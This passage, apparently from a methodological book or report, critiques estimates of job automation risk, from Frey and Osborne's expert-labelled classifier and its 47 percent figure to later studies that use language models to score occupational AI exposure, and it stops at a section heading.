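The best-known example is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment*, the source of the claim that 47 percent of US jobs are at high risk of automation. It long predates today's language models, but researchers still use its scores, including Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) in *Rethinking Automation Risk*. Frey and Osborne also published the label and score of every occupation, so others can check much of their work.

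### Seventy labels from Oxford

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department. For each occupation, they read O\*NET's job description and task list and asked whether the tasks could be "sufficiently specified, conditional on the availability of big data", for "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" to perform them. They gave an occupation a 1 if they considered all its tasks automatable, perhaps after some simplification, and a 0 otherwise. The exhibit clerk would get a 0 because of the inspections and the packing, even though half the job counts as exposed under Eloundou and colleagues' scoring. In total, 37 occupations got a 1 and 33 got a 0.

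*The Future of Employment* doesn't report how many people labelled the occupations or how they settled disagreements. Brandes and Wattenhofer (2016), in *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box*, say that 70 machine learning experts did the labelling, and Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, repeat this figure, citing them. But Brandes and Wattenhofer give no source, and they may have confused the number of experts with the number of occupations labelled. Frey and Osborne thank 15 people by name for suggestions but don't identify any of them as labellers. So the size of this influential panel is unknown, and nobody can calculate how well its members agreed.

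It is also unclear whether the experts judged individual tasks or whole occupations. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Osborne and Frey write that the experts assessed each task of the 70 occupations, but the original paper describes one label per occupation. If separate task labels exist, they would be worth publishing, because a museum worker can dispute a label for the task of packing more easily than one for a whole job.

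### From 70 occupations to 702

To extend the labels, Frey and Osborne chose nine O\*NET variables that describe what they saw as the main obstacles to automation:

- **Perception and manipulation:** finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped spaces or awkward positions.
- **Creative intelligence:** originality and knowledge of the fine arts.
- **Social intelligence:** social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

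For eight of the nine variables, they used O\*NET's rating of the level a job needs. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges quickly is medium and performing open-heart surgery is high. The ninth variable records how often a job involves working in cramped spaces.

They then used a Gaussian process classifier, a model in which occupations with similar values on the nine variables tend to get similar scores. Each occupation is a point in a space with nine dimensions, one for each variable. The classifier gives every point a hidden score *f*, which can be any number, and converts it into a probability:

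probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of −2 gives 12 percent. A label of 1 raises *f* for nearby occupations, a label of 0 lowers it, and the effect fades with distance.

A simplified calculation can estimate the exhibit clerk's probability of automation. Suppose that file clerks, labelled 1, are one unit away and fashion designers, labelled 0, are two units away. If similarity falls with distance *d* as e^(−*d*²/2), it is 0.61 for the file clerks and 0.14 for the designers. Suppose also that a label on an identical occupation would move *f* by 3. Then *f* is 3 × (0.61 − 0.14), or 1.4, and the probability of automation is about 80 percent. If no labelled occupation were near the clerk, *f* would stay close to 0 and the probability close to 50 percent. The full calculation also gives less weight to labelled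 occupations that closely resemble one another and allows for mistaken labels.

Some of the published scores are as follows.

| Occupation | Hand label | Probability of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians and surgeons | 0 | 0.004 |
| Curators | None | 0.007 |
| Surveyors | 1 | 0.38 |
| Museum technicians and conservators | None | 0.59 |
| Bus drivers | 1 | 0.67 |
| Archivists | None | 0.76 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1 | 0.94 |
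| Waiters | 0 | 0.94 |
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 |

Frey and Osborne classed workers as high risk if their occupation had a probability of automation of 0.7 or more. These occupations employed 47 percent of US workers in 2010. Another 19 percent were at medium risk, and 33 percent were at low risk, with a probability below 0.3. They wrote that the high-risk jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two", but did not estimate how many would be.

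The 0.7 cut-off has odd effects even on the occupations that they themselves labelled. Seven of the 37 they had confidently called fully automatable fall below it, including bus drivers and light truck drivers (0.69). Waiters and hunters, which they had called not automatable, are above it. Museum technicians, probably the nearest real occupation to the exhibit clerk, would join the high-risk group if the cut-off were 0.5.

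In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated the share at other cut-offs. They also fitted two versions of logistic regression, a simpler and more common model, to the same 70 labels.

| Cut-off | Frey and Osborne's scores | Logistic regression | Logistic regression with curves and interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.8% |
| 0.7 | 48.2% | 53.9% | 55.0% |
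| 0.9 | 31.2% | 37.6% | 51.2% |
| 0.95 | 16.7% | 30.5% | 46.5% |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the choice between these three models changes the result by less than 7 percentage points. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 more than halves the share based on Frey and Osborne's scores. There is no strong reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.6 or 0.8, so the same scores could have produced several figures other than 47 percent.

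### What an AUC of 0.894 measures

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by fitting it to a random half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. They did this 100 times and reported an average AUC (area under the curve) of 0.894. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen occupation labelled 0. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. The linear model they tried, a form of logistic regression, reached 0.827.

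An AUC of 0.894 is good evidence that the group assigned labels consistently, following some rule closely related to the nine variables. But it is no evidence that the rule is right, because the test compares the classifier's predictions with other labels from the same people.

If all 70 labels were reversed, surgeons would count as automatable and data entry clerks as safe. The classifier treats the two labels symmetrically, so every probability *p* would become 1 − *p*, and the AUC on the reversed labels would still be 0.894. The occupations that had been at low risk, with 33 percent of workers, would become the high-risk group. The AUC therefore can't show which set of labels is correct.

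The labels may follow a consistent rule because the labellers shared a familiar theory about which jobs computers can do. Economists had long distinguished routine work, which follows explicit rules, from other work, and expected computers to replace the routine kind. Coelli and Borland classify 20 of the 70 occupations as routine, and all of those except plumbers were labelled 1. This doesn't make the labels wrong, but we would expect labels based on a shared theory to give a high AUC whether or not the theory still held.

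The AUC also does not depend on the level of the scores. Halving every probability would leave the order and the AUC unchanged, but no occupation would reach 0.7, so the share of jobs at high risk would fall from 47 percent to zero. The test therefore supports the ranking much more than it supports the 47 percent estimate.

Frey and Osborne also concluded from the 100 tests that slight changes to the set of 70 occupations would be unlikely to change the results much. This is reasonable if it means replacing some occupations with others that the same people label in the same way. But the conclusion doesn't cover the possibility that those people were wrong about a whole family of jobs.

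### Labelling only the clear cases

Frey and Osborne labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about, and argued that this reduced the risk of subjective bias. It probably did reduce noise, since people make fewer slips on easy cases. But it may not have reduced shared bias, because members of a group can all be confident in the same wrong answer.

Choosing clear cases to label also made the classifier's task easier. Surgeons and data entry clerks are at opposite ends of almost any scale of automatability, and a classifier that separates them well may do much worse on museum technicians. The AUC of 0.894 measures performance on occupations like the 70 that were labelled, but most of the other 632 were left unlabelled because nobody chose them as clear cases. A fair test would also need labels for some of these.

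The choice of clear cases also affects the distribution of the scores. Most occupations in the full list have a probability near 0 or 1. Frey and Osborne suggested that this could mean two waves of automation separated by a "technological plateau", during which engineers would work on the remaining obstacles. Coelli and Borland argue instead that a classification model trained only on clear yeses and clear noes, in roughly equal numbers, will tend to put most other occupations near one end or the other. Their explanation seems better because it would apply however technology develops. The plateau could be taken seriously only if scores based on a random selection of jobs showed the same pattern.

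### Waiters and accountants

The classifier's result contradicts the label most clearly for waiters. The group gave them a 0, but their score is 0.94, presumably because their values on the nine variables resemble those of occupations with a 1, such as cashiers and fast food cooks. Osborne and Frey present this as a success, writing that the algorithm "was proven right" in 2016, when the restaurant chain Eatsa opened without waiters.

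This is weak evidence, because a restaurant designed to do without waiters shows only that some customers will accept a different kind of service. Machines may still be unable to do everything a waiter does in an ordinary restaurant. And if the classifier was right, the experts were wrong about one of the 70 occupations they felt surest of, which casts doubt on the other 69 labels. Six labelled occupations have scores on the opposite side of 0.5 from their labels, and without outside evidence there is no way to tell whether the experts or the model made the error in each case.

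The group gave accountants a label of 1, and the classifier gave them a similar score of 0.94. Coelli and Borland argue that the label is wrong, quoting O\*NET's list of tasks. Accountants interview workers, supervise audits, discuss regulation with company officials and design record-keeping systems. It is hard to see how anyone reading that list in 2013 could have thought that the computers of the time could do all of it. Coelli and Borland also thought that AI couldn't interpret financial information, which is no longer a good argument, since language models now routinely interpret documents. But later progress doesn't make the label correct, because it was supposed to describe the equipment of 2013.

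If this was a mistake, the classifier could hardly have corrected it, because tax examiners, credit analysts, loan officers, claims adjusters and insurance underwriters were also labelled 1. A model of this kind can override a label that differs from those of similar occupations, as it did with waiters. When the labellers make the same mistake about a whole group of similar occupations, the labels agree with one another, so the model keeps the error and extends it to unlabelled jobs such as budget analysts, who also scored 0.94.

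Coelli and Borland find a possible source of such an error in the question, under which labellers had to assume that big data would be available. Collecting information is a large part of many jobs, so this assumption excludes some of the work that the label is meant to assess. Thirteen of the occupations labelled 1 involve non-routine mental work. In twelve of these, the importance and required level of "getting information" are at least as high as in the average occupation.

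They also suspect that machine learning researchers overrate the effects of machine learning, as surgeons have been known to overrate surgery. That is plausible, because people who expect little of a technology seldom spend their careers on it, but there is no direct evidence on whether the people who labelled these jobs did so.

Coelli and Borland also criticize the choice of the nine variables. They point out that O\*NET offers 246 characteristics, and that Frey and Osborne give no detailed reason for preferring these nine to others, such as writing or complex problem-solving. The average level of manual dexterity is higher in the high-risk group (36) than in the low-risk group (22), although jobs that need more dexterity should have lower scores if it is an obstacle to automation. This is probably because manual jobs tend to need less originality and persuasion, and those variables dominated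 the labels. Coelli and Borland add that a real obstacle should be enough to stop automation by itself, and they doubt that the model can represent this. For example, a plumber who has to work under a sink is hard to replace even if the job involves little negotiation.

Brandes and Wattenhofer looked for suspicious scores in another way. They estimated a probability for every task so that related tasks had similar probabilities and each job's tasks averaged out to the job's score from Frey and Osborne. Then they left out one job at a time and predicted its score from related tasks in other jobs. More than half of the predictions were within 20 percentage points of the published score, but some were far off. Compensation and benefits managers had a published score of 96 percent and a predicted score of 9 percent, while first-line supervisors of production workers had a published score of 1.6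 percent and a predicted score of 83 percent. Computer programmers and application developers had published scores of 48 percent and 4 percent, although the two jobs share many tasks.

This check is useful for finding inconsistencies, and any team could run it before publishing. It can't find an error that affects all the related jobs, because the predictions are based on Frey and Osborne's scores for those jobs. It also doesn't produce believable labels for single tasks. For judges, the calculation labeled writing case decisions as fully automatable and researching legal issues as not automatable at all.

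The scores could fail to predict later changes in employment even if the labels were right, because wages, regulation and demand also affect employment. The 2013 paper did not predict such changes, and Osborne and Frey stress that the 47 percent figure describes what is technically possible. They compare it with farming, which employed more than 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and now employs less than 2 percent. The comparison shows that a change of this size can happen over a century, but not whether the right figure in 2013 was 47 percent or 20 percent.

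### How the same labels produced 9 and 14 percent

Two later studies started from Frey and Osborne's work and reached much lower figures. Both used PIAAC, an OECD survey of adults' skills that also asks people what they do at work, so it can distinguish an accountant who spends the day with clients from one who spends it on spreadsheets.

In *Revisiting the risk of automation* (2017), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores vary with the tasks that individual American workers report. They used that relationship to calculate a risk for each worker, as Coelli and Borland explain, and found that 9 percent of US jobs were at high risk. In *Automation, skills use and training* (2018), Nedelkoska and Quintini used the original 70 labels. They fitted a model to Canadian data, which have more detailed occupation codes, then applied it to other OECD countries and found that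 14 percent of jobs there were at high risk. Their figure for the United States, which is the one to compare with Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, was 10 percent, according to Lorenz and colleagues.

Both groups explained the gap by variation within occupations. Accountants do not all have the same tasks, so some of their jobs may be safe even if the occupation as a whole scores 0.94. Osborne and Frey replied that taxi drivers and cashiers do much the same work everywhere, and that employers often simplify tasks to suit a new machine. Farm labourers' work in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, but tractors eventually reached nearly all of those in rich countries.

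A further difficulty with this explanation is that variation moves workers across the 0.7 cut-off in both directions. If some workers in an occupation with a score of 0.75 are really at 0.6, others in an occupation with a score of 0.65 are really at 0.8. Variation lowers the total only if more workers fall below the cut-off than rise above it, which may well happen when many occupations have scores a little over 0.7.

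The choice of model can lower the estimated share of workers at high risk even if everyone in an occupation does identical work. Suppose five occupations of equal size have automation probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.95. If high risk means a probability over 0.7, 40 percent of workers are at high risk. If a researcher instead predicts these probabilities from survey questions only loosely related to automation, the predictions will be closer to the average because the questions provide little information. They might be 0.32, 0.34, 0.50, 0.66 and 0.68. The average is still 0.50 and the occupations are in the same order, but no workers are counted as high risk.

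There are signs that this happened. Osborne and Frey report that the median job in the OECD study had a 48 percent probability of automation. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 would add the 32 percent of jobs with probabilities between 50 and 70 percent, raising the OECD share to 46 percent, compared with 64 percent for Frey and Osborne's scores in the United States. Frey and Osborne's share is more than three times the OECD's at 0.7, but only 1.4 times at 0.5. Coelli and Borland also attribute the 9 percent mainly to the data. The PIAAC data available to Arntz and colleagues divide workers into only 39 broad occupation groups, which hide many of the differences between occupations.

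Osborne and Frey made two other objections. The 9 percent study used workers' sex, education and income to predict the risk, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would appear less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who had driven a taxi for decades. This is a fair criticism, as the cars would replace both or neither. They also argued that their own model is better than the OECD's because it has a higher AUC on the 70 labels. A higher AUC means that their classifier reproduces the labels more accurately, which makes the estimate worse if the labels are too high for office work.

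### Thirty-five experts in Austria

Lorenz and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these explanations. Between December 2017 and January 2018, they surveyed 35 people, including 21 experts or academics in machine learning and 14 representatives of Austrian companies. They started with two Vienna meetup groups and let participants pass the survey on, so the response rate is unknown. For each of about 100 common professions, the experts answered yes or no to whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over the characteristic tasks "to a significant degree within the next 10 years". This condition is much weaker than Frey and Osborne's, which required every task to be automatable.

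At least 75 percent of the surveyed experts gave the same answer for 45 professions, answering no for 29 and yes for 16. Waiters were among the noes, with only 18 percent of experts saying yes. For accountants, 63 percent said yes, which was not enough for a label. The figure was 93 percent for accounting and bookkeeping clerks, whose work is more routine. This panel would have left accountants out of the clear cases even under its weaker condition, which supports Coelli and Borland's doubts about the original label. The academics said yes slightly more often than the company representatives, which is also weak evidence for the suspicion about technology experts.

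The researchers then linked the answers to German workers in PIAAC, fitted several models and used them to predict the risk for 2,051 Austrian workers. The yes/no models used a label of 1 or 0 for each profession, while the fractional model used the share of experts who said yes, which was 0.63 for accountants. The cut-off for high risk was 0.7 throughout.

| Labels used | Tasks used | Share at high risk |
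|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, at least 90% agreement | Each worker's own | 57% |
| Yes/no, at least 75% agreement | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Yes/no, simple majority | Each worker's own | 24% |
| Share of experts saying yes | The occupation's typical tasks | 20% |
| Share of experts saying yes | Each worker's own | 12% |

The same 35 people supplied every figure in the last column. Replacing each worker's own tasks with typical ones for the occupation raises the share by 8 points, from 12 to 20 percent, so variation within occupations matters. But switching from the yes/no model with 75 percent agreement to the fractional model changes the share by 33 points.

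Much of that 33-point difference comes from leaving out the professions on which the experts were divided. When the yes/no model includes them, the share falls from 45 to 24 percent. Using the exact share of yes answers instead of the majority's answer lowers it by another 12 points. Making these changes in a different order would probably change the size of each effect. Requiring 90 percent agreement raises the share to 57 percent. These results are the best available evidence on how Frey and Osborne's choice of clear cases may have affected their result, although they concern a different country and a different question.

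The order of the broad occupation groups barely changed between the yes/no and fractional models, and clerical workers were at the top in both. The estimated levels were less stable than the ranking, as with the nine language models that rated British jobs.

Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower figures more plausible, partly because the fractional model was slightly better at predicting data not used to fit it, with a correlation of 0.68 compared with a little over 0.6. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fractional model predicts a share of experts and the other model predicts a yes or no. A 0.7 from the fractional model means that it expects about 70 percent of the experts to say yes, not that the risk of automation is 70 percent. If, for each profession in Austria, 60 percent of the experts said yes, the fractional model would put nobody at high risk, even though a majority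 of the panel would expect technology to take over much of everyone's work. The fractional model retains information that is lost in yes/no labels, which is a good reason to use it, but it needs its own cut-off or none at all.

### More raters and smaller items

Osborne's later study with Duckworth and Graham, *Inferring Work Task Automatability from AI Expert Evidence* (2019), avoids several of these problems. The researchers collected about 4,600 ratings from 156 experts, who judged tasks instead of whole occupations. They then used a Bayesian model to estimate from these ratings how automatable more than 2,000 work activities are, with a stated uncertainty for each estimate.

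Bayesian combination can take account of the fact that some raters say yes more readily than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are automatable. Rater A says yes to 90 percent of the automatable tasks and 60 percent of the rest. Rater B is stricter, and says yes to 60 percent of the automatable tasks and 10 percent of the rest. The answers for a single task then lead to these probabilities:

| Rater A | Rater B | Probability that the task is automatable |
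|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% |
| No | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 40% |
| No | No | 10% |

In the second row, A's no multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.4 and B's yes multiplies them by 0.6/0.1. The product is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 60 percent. A majority vote would treat the two middle rows as ties, although B's yes is much more informative than A's.

In practice, nobody knows the raters' tendencies beforehand, so a model has to estimate them from the pattern of agreement. This works only if the raters' tasks overlap enough, and 29 ratings per person is not a lot. The model also can't detect shared bias, because it treats raters who all make the same mistake as reliable.

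The stated uncertainty is useful because it varies by activity. A prediction can be fairly precise for an activity that closely resembles several rated ones, but should have a wide range for an unusual one. Frey and Osborne's list gives a single probability for each occupation, so readers can't tell whether museum technicians got 0.59 because similar jobs had conflicting labels or because no labelled job was similar. But the ranges in the newer study indicate only how well the model can predict what these experts would say, not how well it can predict what machines can do.

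### Checks to run before publishing

A team that can label only 70 occupations should choose at least some of them at random, and label those even when it is unsure. If it draws all 70 at random, with probability proportional to employment, it can estimate the share of automatable jobs without a model. For example, if 33 of the 70 are labelled 1, the estimate is 47 percent, with a sampling margin of about 12 percentage points either way, assuming the labels are right. If the classifier's figure is far outside that range, something is wrong with the classifier or the cut-off. The labellers should also record how sure they are of each answer, so that the team can report the AUC separately for easy and hard cases.

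To see how much ordinary labelling mistakes matter, the team can reverse seven of the 70 labels at random, refit the model and recalculate the share, then repeat this a thousand times and look at the spread of the results. Random flips partly cancel out, so the team should also reverse the labels of a whole family of jobs at once. With Frey and Osborne's data, a good choice would be accountants, tax examiners, credit analysts, loan officers, claims adjusters and insurance underwriters. If reversing these six labels moves the national figure by 10 points, the figure depends heavily on one opinion about financial work, and the team should ask a second panel to look at those jobs. Frey and Osborne's 100 tests don't replace this check, because they left out some labels but didn't change any.

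**The team should try other models**, including different classifiers, variables, cut-offs and forms of the label. With only 70 labels, quite different sets of variables can perform well. Perkio's *The Future of Work*, a student project that Osborne supervised, used the same kind of classifier to search for the best set and ended up with only originality and service orientation, leaving out dexterity and cramped spaces. Cramped spaces may still be hard for robots, so this shows that a good fit to 70 labels can't establish which obstacles are real. The team should publish the high-risk share from every reasonable version, along with the correlation between the rankings. If the rankings agree but the shares run from 12 to 57 percent, as they did in Austria, the team can defend a statement about which jobs are more at risk than others, but not a single national percentage.

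## Extending expert labels with language models

Frey and Osborne's classifier used only nine numbers for each occupation. A language model can read the task description itself, so many researchers now use one for the extrapolation. They write a rubric that defines each label in words, and people label some of the tasks. The model then uses the rubric to label the rest, usually thousands of tasks, one at a time. This costs far less than having a panel label them.

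A team can use the human labels to adjust the rubric until the model mostly agrees with people, give them to the model as examples, or hold them back to measure its errors. Only held-back labels give an independent check on the final figure. Some recent studies use no human labels.

### The E0–E3 rubric

Eloundou and colleagues set the pattern in *GPTs are GPTs*. Their rubric has four labels, which fit the exhibit clerk's tasks as follows.

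| Label | Meaning | The clerk's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI can't halve the time without a loss of quality | Packing objects |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve the time | Writing loan letters |
| E2 | Only extra software built on the model can halve it | Updating the database |
| E3 | Only a system that also handles images can halve it | Inspecting for damage, if photographs were enough |

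E1 scores 1, E2 and E3 score 0.5 and E0 scores 0, as in the clerk's example.

The human labellers were the researchers themselves and experienced annotators who had reviewed GPT models' output for OpenAI, which makes the models. They labelled O\*NET's general work activities and a subset of the tasks. GPT-4 labelled every combination of task and occupation, after the researchers slightly reworded the rubric to bring its answers closer to a set of human labels. Later studies mostly use GPT-4's scores rather than the human ones.

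People and GPT-4 gave the same label to 65.6 percent of tasks when E3 was counted as E2, leaving three possible labels. They agreed more often on two simpler questions, but some of that agreement would occur by chance.

| What counts as exposed | People said yes | GPT-4 said yes | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 15% | 14% | 80.8% | 75% | 0.22 |
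| E1, E2 or E3 | 47% | 56% | 82.1% | 50% | 0.65 |

The two agreement rates are almost equal, but the first is hardly better than chance. When only E1 counted as exposed, people and GPT-4 each rated about 85 percent of tasks as not exposed, so they would have agreed on most tasks even if they had picked the exposed ones at random. The figures imply that GPT-4 gave an E1 to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1, so the two hardly agreed on which tasks a chatbot could speed up by itself, though they agreed closely on how many there were.

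### A measurement from 2023

GPT-4's labels describe the AI of early 2023, when handling images was unusual enough to need its own label. They are still widely used. Cohere (2026), an AI company, found that the International Monetary Fund and the OECD cite the study's headline figures and that US Senate proposals refer to them. The labels are suitable for describing 2023, for instance to test whether jobs that looked exposed then have lost workers since, but a government choosing whom to retrain in 2026 needs newer scores.

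Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, object that a model asked for a label with no supporting material gives no evidence, visible reasoning or outside validation. The last point is a little unfair to Eloundou and colleagues, who did compare GPT-4's labels with people's. But the annotators didn't come from a wide range of occupations, so the comparison couldn't reveal mistakes that they and GPT-4 both made about the work.

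### The ILO's index, step by step

In 2023, the ILO took its first set of task scores directly from GPT-4. For the 2025 index behind the "one in four" figure, Gmyrek and colleagues started with human input. Each step in their process addresses a different kind of error.

| Step | Error it reduces | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a representative sample of 2,861 tasks from the nearly 30,000 in the Polish classification | The distortion that comes from labelling only clear cases | The sample may miss unusual tasks |
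| Have 1,640 workers rate tasks from their own line of work | Outsiders' ignorance of the job, individual lean and noise | Misconceptions about AI that workers share |
| Have experts compare notes in Delphi-style rounds and review the ratings | Some of those misconceptions | Mistakes that the experts share |
| Have a language model, supplied with the reviewed ratings, score the other tasks | None: this step extends the coverage | Extrapolation error |

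The 52,558 ratings come to about 18 per task. With the invented values from the first section, 0.15 for a rater's lean and 0.20 for noise, one worker's rating would typically be off by 0.25 and an average of 18 ratings by about 0.06, not counting any bias the workers share.

The experts review the workers' ratings before the language model extends them. If they had reviewed only the final occupation scores, they would have had to guess which task ratings were wrong.

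In the last step, the model starts from human ratings, which should keep the overall level of its scores closer to what people would say than a rubric alone would. But the model also scores tasks from the international classification, and these scores apply in every country. A bookkeeper in a country where most firms keep paper records gets the same score as one in Warsaw, and collecting more Polish ratings would not change that. The ILO acknowledges in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that exposure indices vary widely with the method.

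### The same rubric with different models

Exposure scores depend on which language model applies the rubric. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave the same rubric and tasks to three frontier models, and mean exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and gives the range as 0.14 to 0.51. The models agreed on 57 to 73 percent of the labels, about as often as GPT-4 had agreed with people in 2023.

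Several accounts of the study confuse shares of tasks with shares of jobs. The 0.14 and 0.51 are average exposure scores, but IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an opinion article by Yin, presents 14 and 51 percent as shares of occupations. Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* gives similar figures as the share of jobs at risk. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* applies the 14 to 51 percent to the tasks of an average job and separately reports that 3 to 51 percent of occupations are at high risk. Applying a threshold thus widened the gap between estimates from 3.6-fold to 17-fold.

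Yin and colleagues then used each model's scores to estimate AI's effect on employment with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change over time among more exposed workers or places with the change among less exposed ones. In the data on individuals, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold between models. In the data on counties, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant negative effect to a positive one that was not significant. The positive estimate is compatible with no effect, so it isn't evidence that AI created jobs, although the IZA article describes it as a prediction of employment gains.

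A difference in the level of the scores can't produce this change of sign by itself. If one model's scores were exactly 3.6 times another's, the estimated effect per point of exposure would be 3.6 times smaller but have the same sign. The models must also have ordered or spaced the jobs differently. Northwestern University quotes Yin as saying that their rankings "barely correlate". By contrast, the nine models that rated British jobs ranked them in largely the same order.

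The design of the rubric may explain part of this conflict, because narrow questions leave less to interpretation than the single question of whether AI could halve the time a task takes. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked how easily AI could learn each task by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback. Their models first checked whether the task needs a physical body, in which case it scored zero, and then rated eight features from 1 to 10. The main model's occupation scores correlated at 0.97 with those of two other models, and the three models' mean scores ranged only from 29.0 to 33.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

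Some of that agreement was easy to get. The main model scored 44 percent of tasks as zero, and any sensible rater would rate dishwashers as less exposed than payroll clerks. The correlation across all occupations can therefore be very high even when models disagree about office jobs, which are of most interest. For example, the Financial Times reports that economists were 10 percent exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50 percent according to GPT-5 and 80 percent according to Claude. Teams should also report the correlation among office jobs alone.

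### Why the order can be right and the level wrong

Comparing models with one another can't show which is closest to human judgment. For *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared them with human ratings instead. They had 45,796 ratings by US workers of AI responses to tasks from occupations the workers had experience in. The scale ran from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. Lyu and Thompson tested 33 set-ups of language-model raters against 4,501 of these ratings. Their study concerns the order of AI responses, not of jobs, but a model that rates exposure faces the same difficulty.

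Workers found 61.1 percent of the responses acceptable, while the models' figures ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 percent. When workers scored two responses to the same task differently, the median set-up favoured the one they had scored higher about 63 percent of the time, modestly better than the 50 percent expected by chance. A simple statistical model based on the words in the response did slightly better. Only one worker rated each response, so some of the disagreement is probably noise in the workers' ratings. This noise largely cancels out in an average, so it can't explain a gap between 3 and 61 percent.

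Suppose a museum registrar scores four draft loan letters 4, 6, 7 and 8, and a model scores them 2, 4, 5 and 6. Both rank the letters in the same order, but if a letter needs a 7 to be sent, two would go out under the registrar's scores and none under the model's. A rater can rank the letters by comparing how clear and complete they are. Deciding how many are good enough also requires knowing the museum's standards, which aren't in the letters. Exposure labels have the same problem. A task description makes it fairly clear that AI helps more with writing letters than with packing, but not how long a letter takes today or how much checking an AI draft would need.

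How well a model ranked responses was a poor guide to how close its scores were to the workers'. Claude Opus 4.7 and a model trained on the workers' ratings ranked responses equally well, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart on the nine-point scale. A model could also match the workers' average and still get the acceptance rate wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's average was within 0.12 points of the workers', but it accepted 78.4 percent of the responses because its scores bunched around the cut-off.

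### Correcting the level with human labels

A random sample of expert labels can correct a model's estimate of the share of tasks that are exposed. Suppose a model labels 10,000 tasks and finds 42 percent of them exposed. Experts then label a random sample of 300 of these tasks under the same rubric, without seeing the model's answers. In this sample, the model labeled 44 percent of the tasks exposed and the experts 30 percent, so the model is 14 points too high by the experts' standard. Subtracting 14 from 42 gives a corrected share of 28 percent, with a margin of error that depends mostly on the 300-task sample.

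A single correction fixes the total but may leave the estimates for particular jobs badly wrong. *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2023) lists scores from experts and from several models.

GPT-4 and the experts nearly agreed on engineers, with scores of 0.36 and 0.37, but for aircraft and marine technicians GPT-4 gave 0.09 and the experts again gave 0.37. Raising all of GPT-4's scores by the average gap would make the engineers' score too high and leave the technicians' too low. A team publishing separate scores for groups of jobs needs human labels for a sample from each group.

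The correction also has to target the figure the team will publish. When Lyu and Thompson adjusted the models' scores to match the workers' average, the share of acceptable responses was still off by a median of 10.7 points. Adjusting for the share itself reduced the error to at most 0.1 points. But using a constant in place of the models' scores worked about as well, so a team could have ignored the models and reported the share in the human sample.

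The model is useful only if its labels also help predict which items people will say yes to. In Lyu and Thompson's data, the best set-up explained 8.5 percent of the variation in workers' ratings, so it added very little to the human sample. GPT-4's exposure labels in *GPTs are GPTs*, judged by squaring the reported correlations, explain about 43 percent of the variation in the human labels when E2 and E3 count as exposed, but only 5 percent when E1 alone does. Even when the model helps, the corrected figure can only be as good as the human labels, and it keeps any bias the labellers share.

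### Setting the level without human labels

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi tried other ways of setting the level in *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). They had seven freely downloadable models label 18,796 task-occupation pairs, using an E0–E3 rubric updated for the AI of 2026. In some versions, they also gave the models news and research passages, facts about the workplace and an instruction to base the label on the most time-consuming part of the task. In some, they weighted the seven models to fit data on how people use Claude.

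| Version | Mean task score | US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels from 2023 | 0.35 | 36.2 million |
| Seven models, rubric only | 0.47 | 69.0 million |
| With weighting to Claude use | 0.38 | 49.9 million |
| With context | 0.31 | 39.0 million |
| With both | 0.26 | 30.1 million |

Giving the models context cut the estimated number of exposed workers by 30 million, but it didn't make them better at identifying which tasks people use Claude for. It may still have made the overall estimate of exposure more accurate, though this can't be checked directly without human labels. For example, the instruction about the slowest part of the task stops a small amount of paperwork from making a physical job look exposed.

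Usage data are a poor substitute for those labels. About 92 percent of the tasks had no recorded Claude use, which may mean that AI can't help, that workers haven't tried it or that they use another product. Fitting the weights to so many zeros favours the model with the lowest scores, which ended up with half the total weight. The fit also shifted estimated exposure towards the well-paid office jobs in which people use Claude most. Mouchel and colleagues therefore recommend the version without usage data for describing what AI can do. They also acknowledge that nobody outside the project has validated the labels, and propose that people with experience of the occupations label a random sample of contested tasks.

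Even that wouldn't settle how much weight E2 and E3 should get. With zero weight, 5.5 million workers score above 0.5 under GPT-4's labels and 13.9 million under the version with context. With full weight, the figures are 74.1 million and 48.7 million. Whether the newer index shows more exposure than the old one or less depends on the weight given to software that nobody has built yet. Experts can judge whether such software would halve the time a task takes, but the weight it deserves today depends on what the index is for. A team should publish the results for several weights.

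### Are higher scores error or progress?

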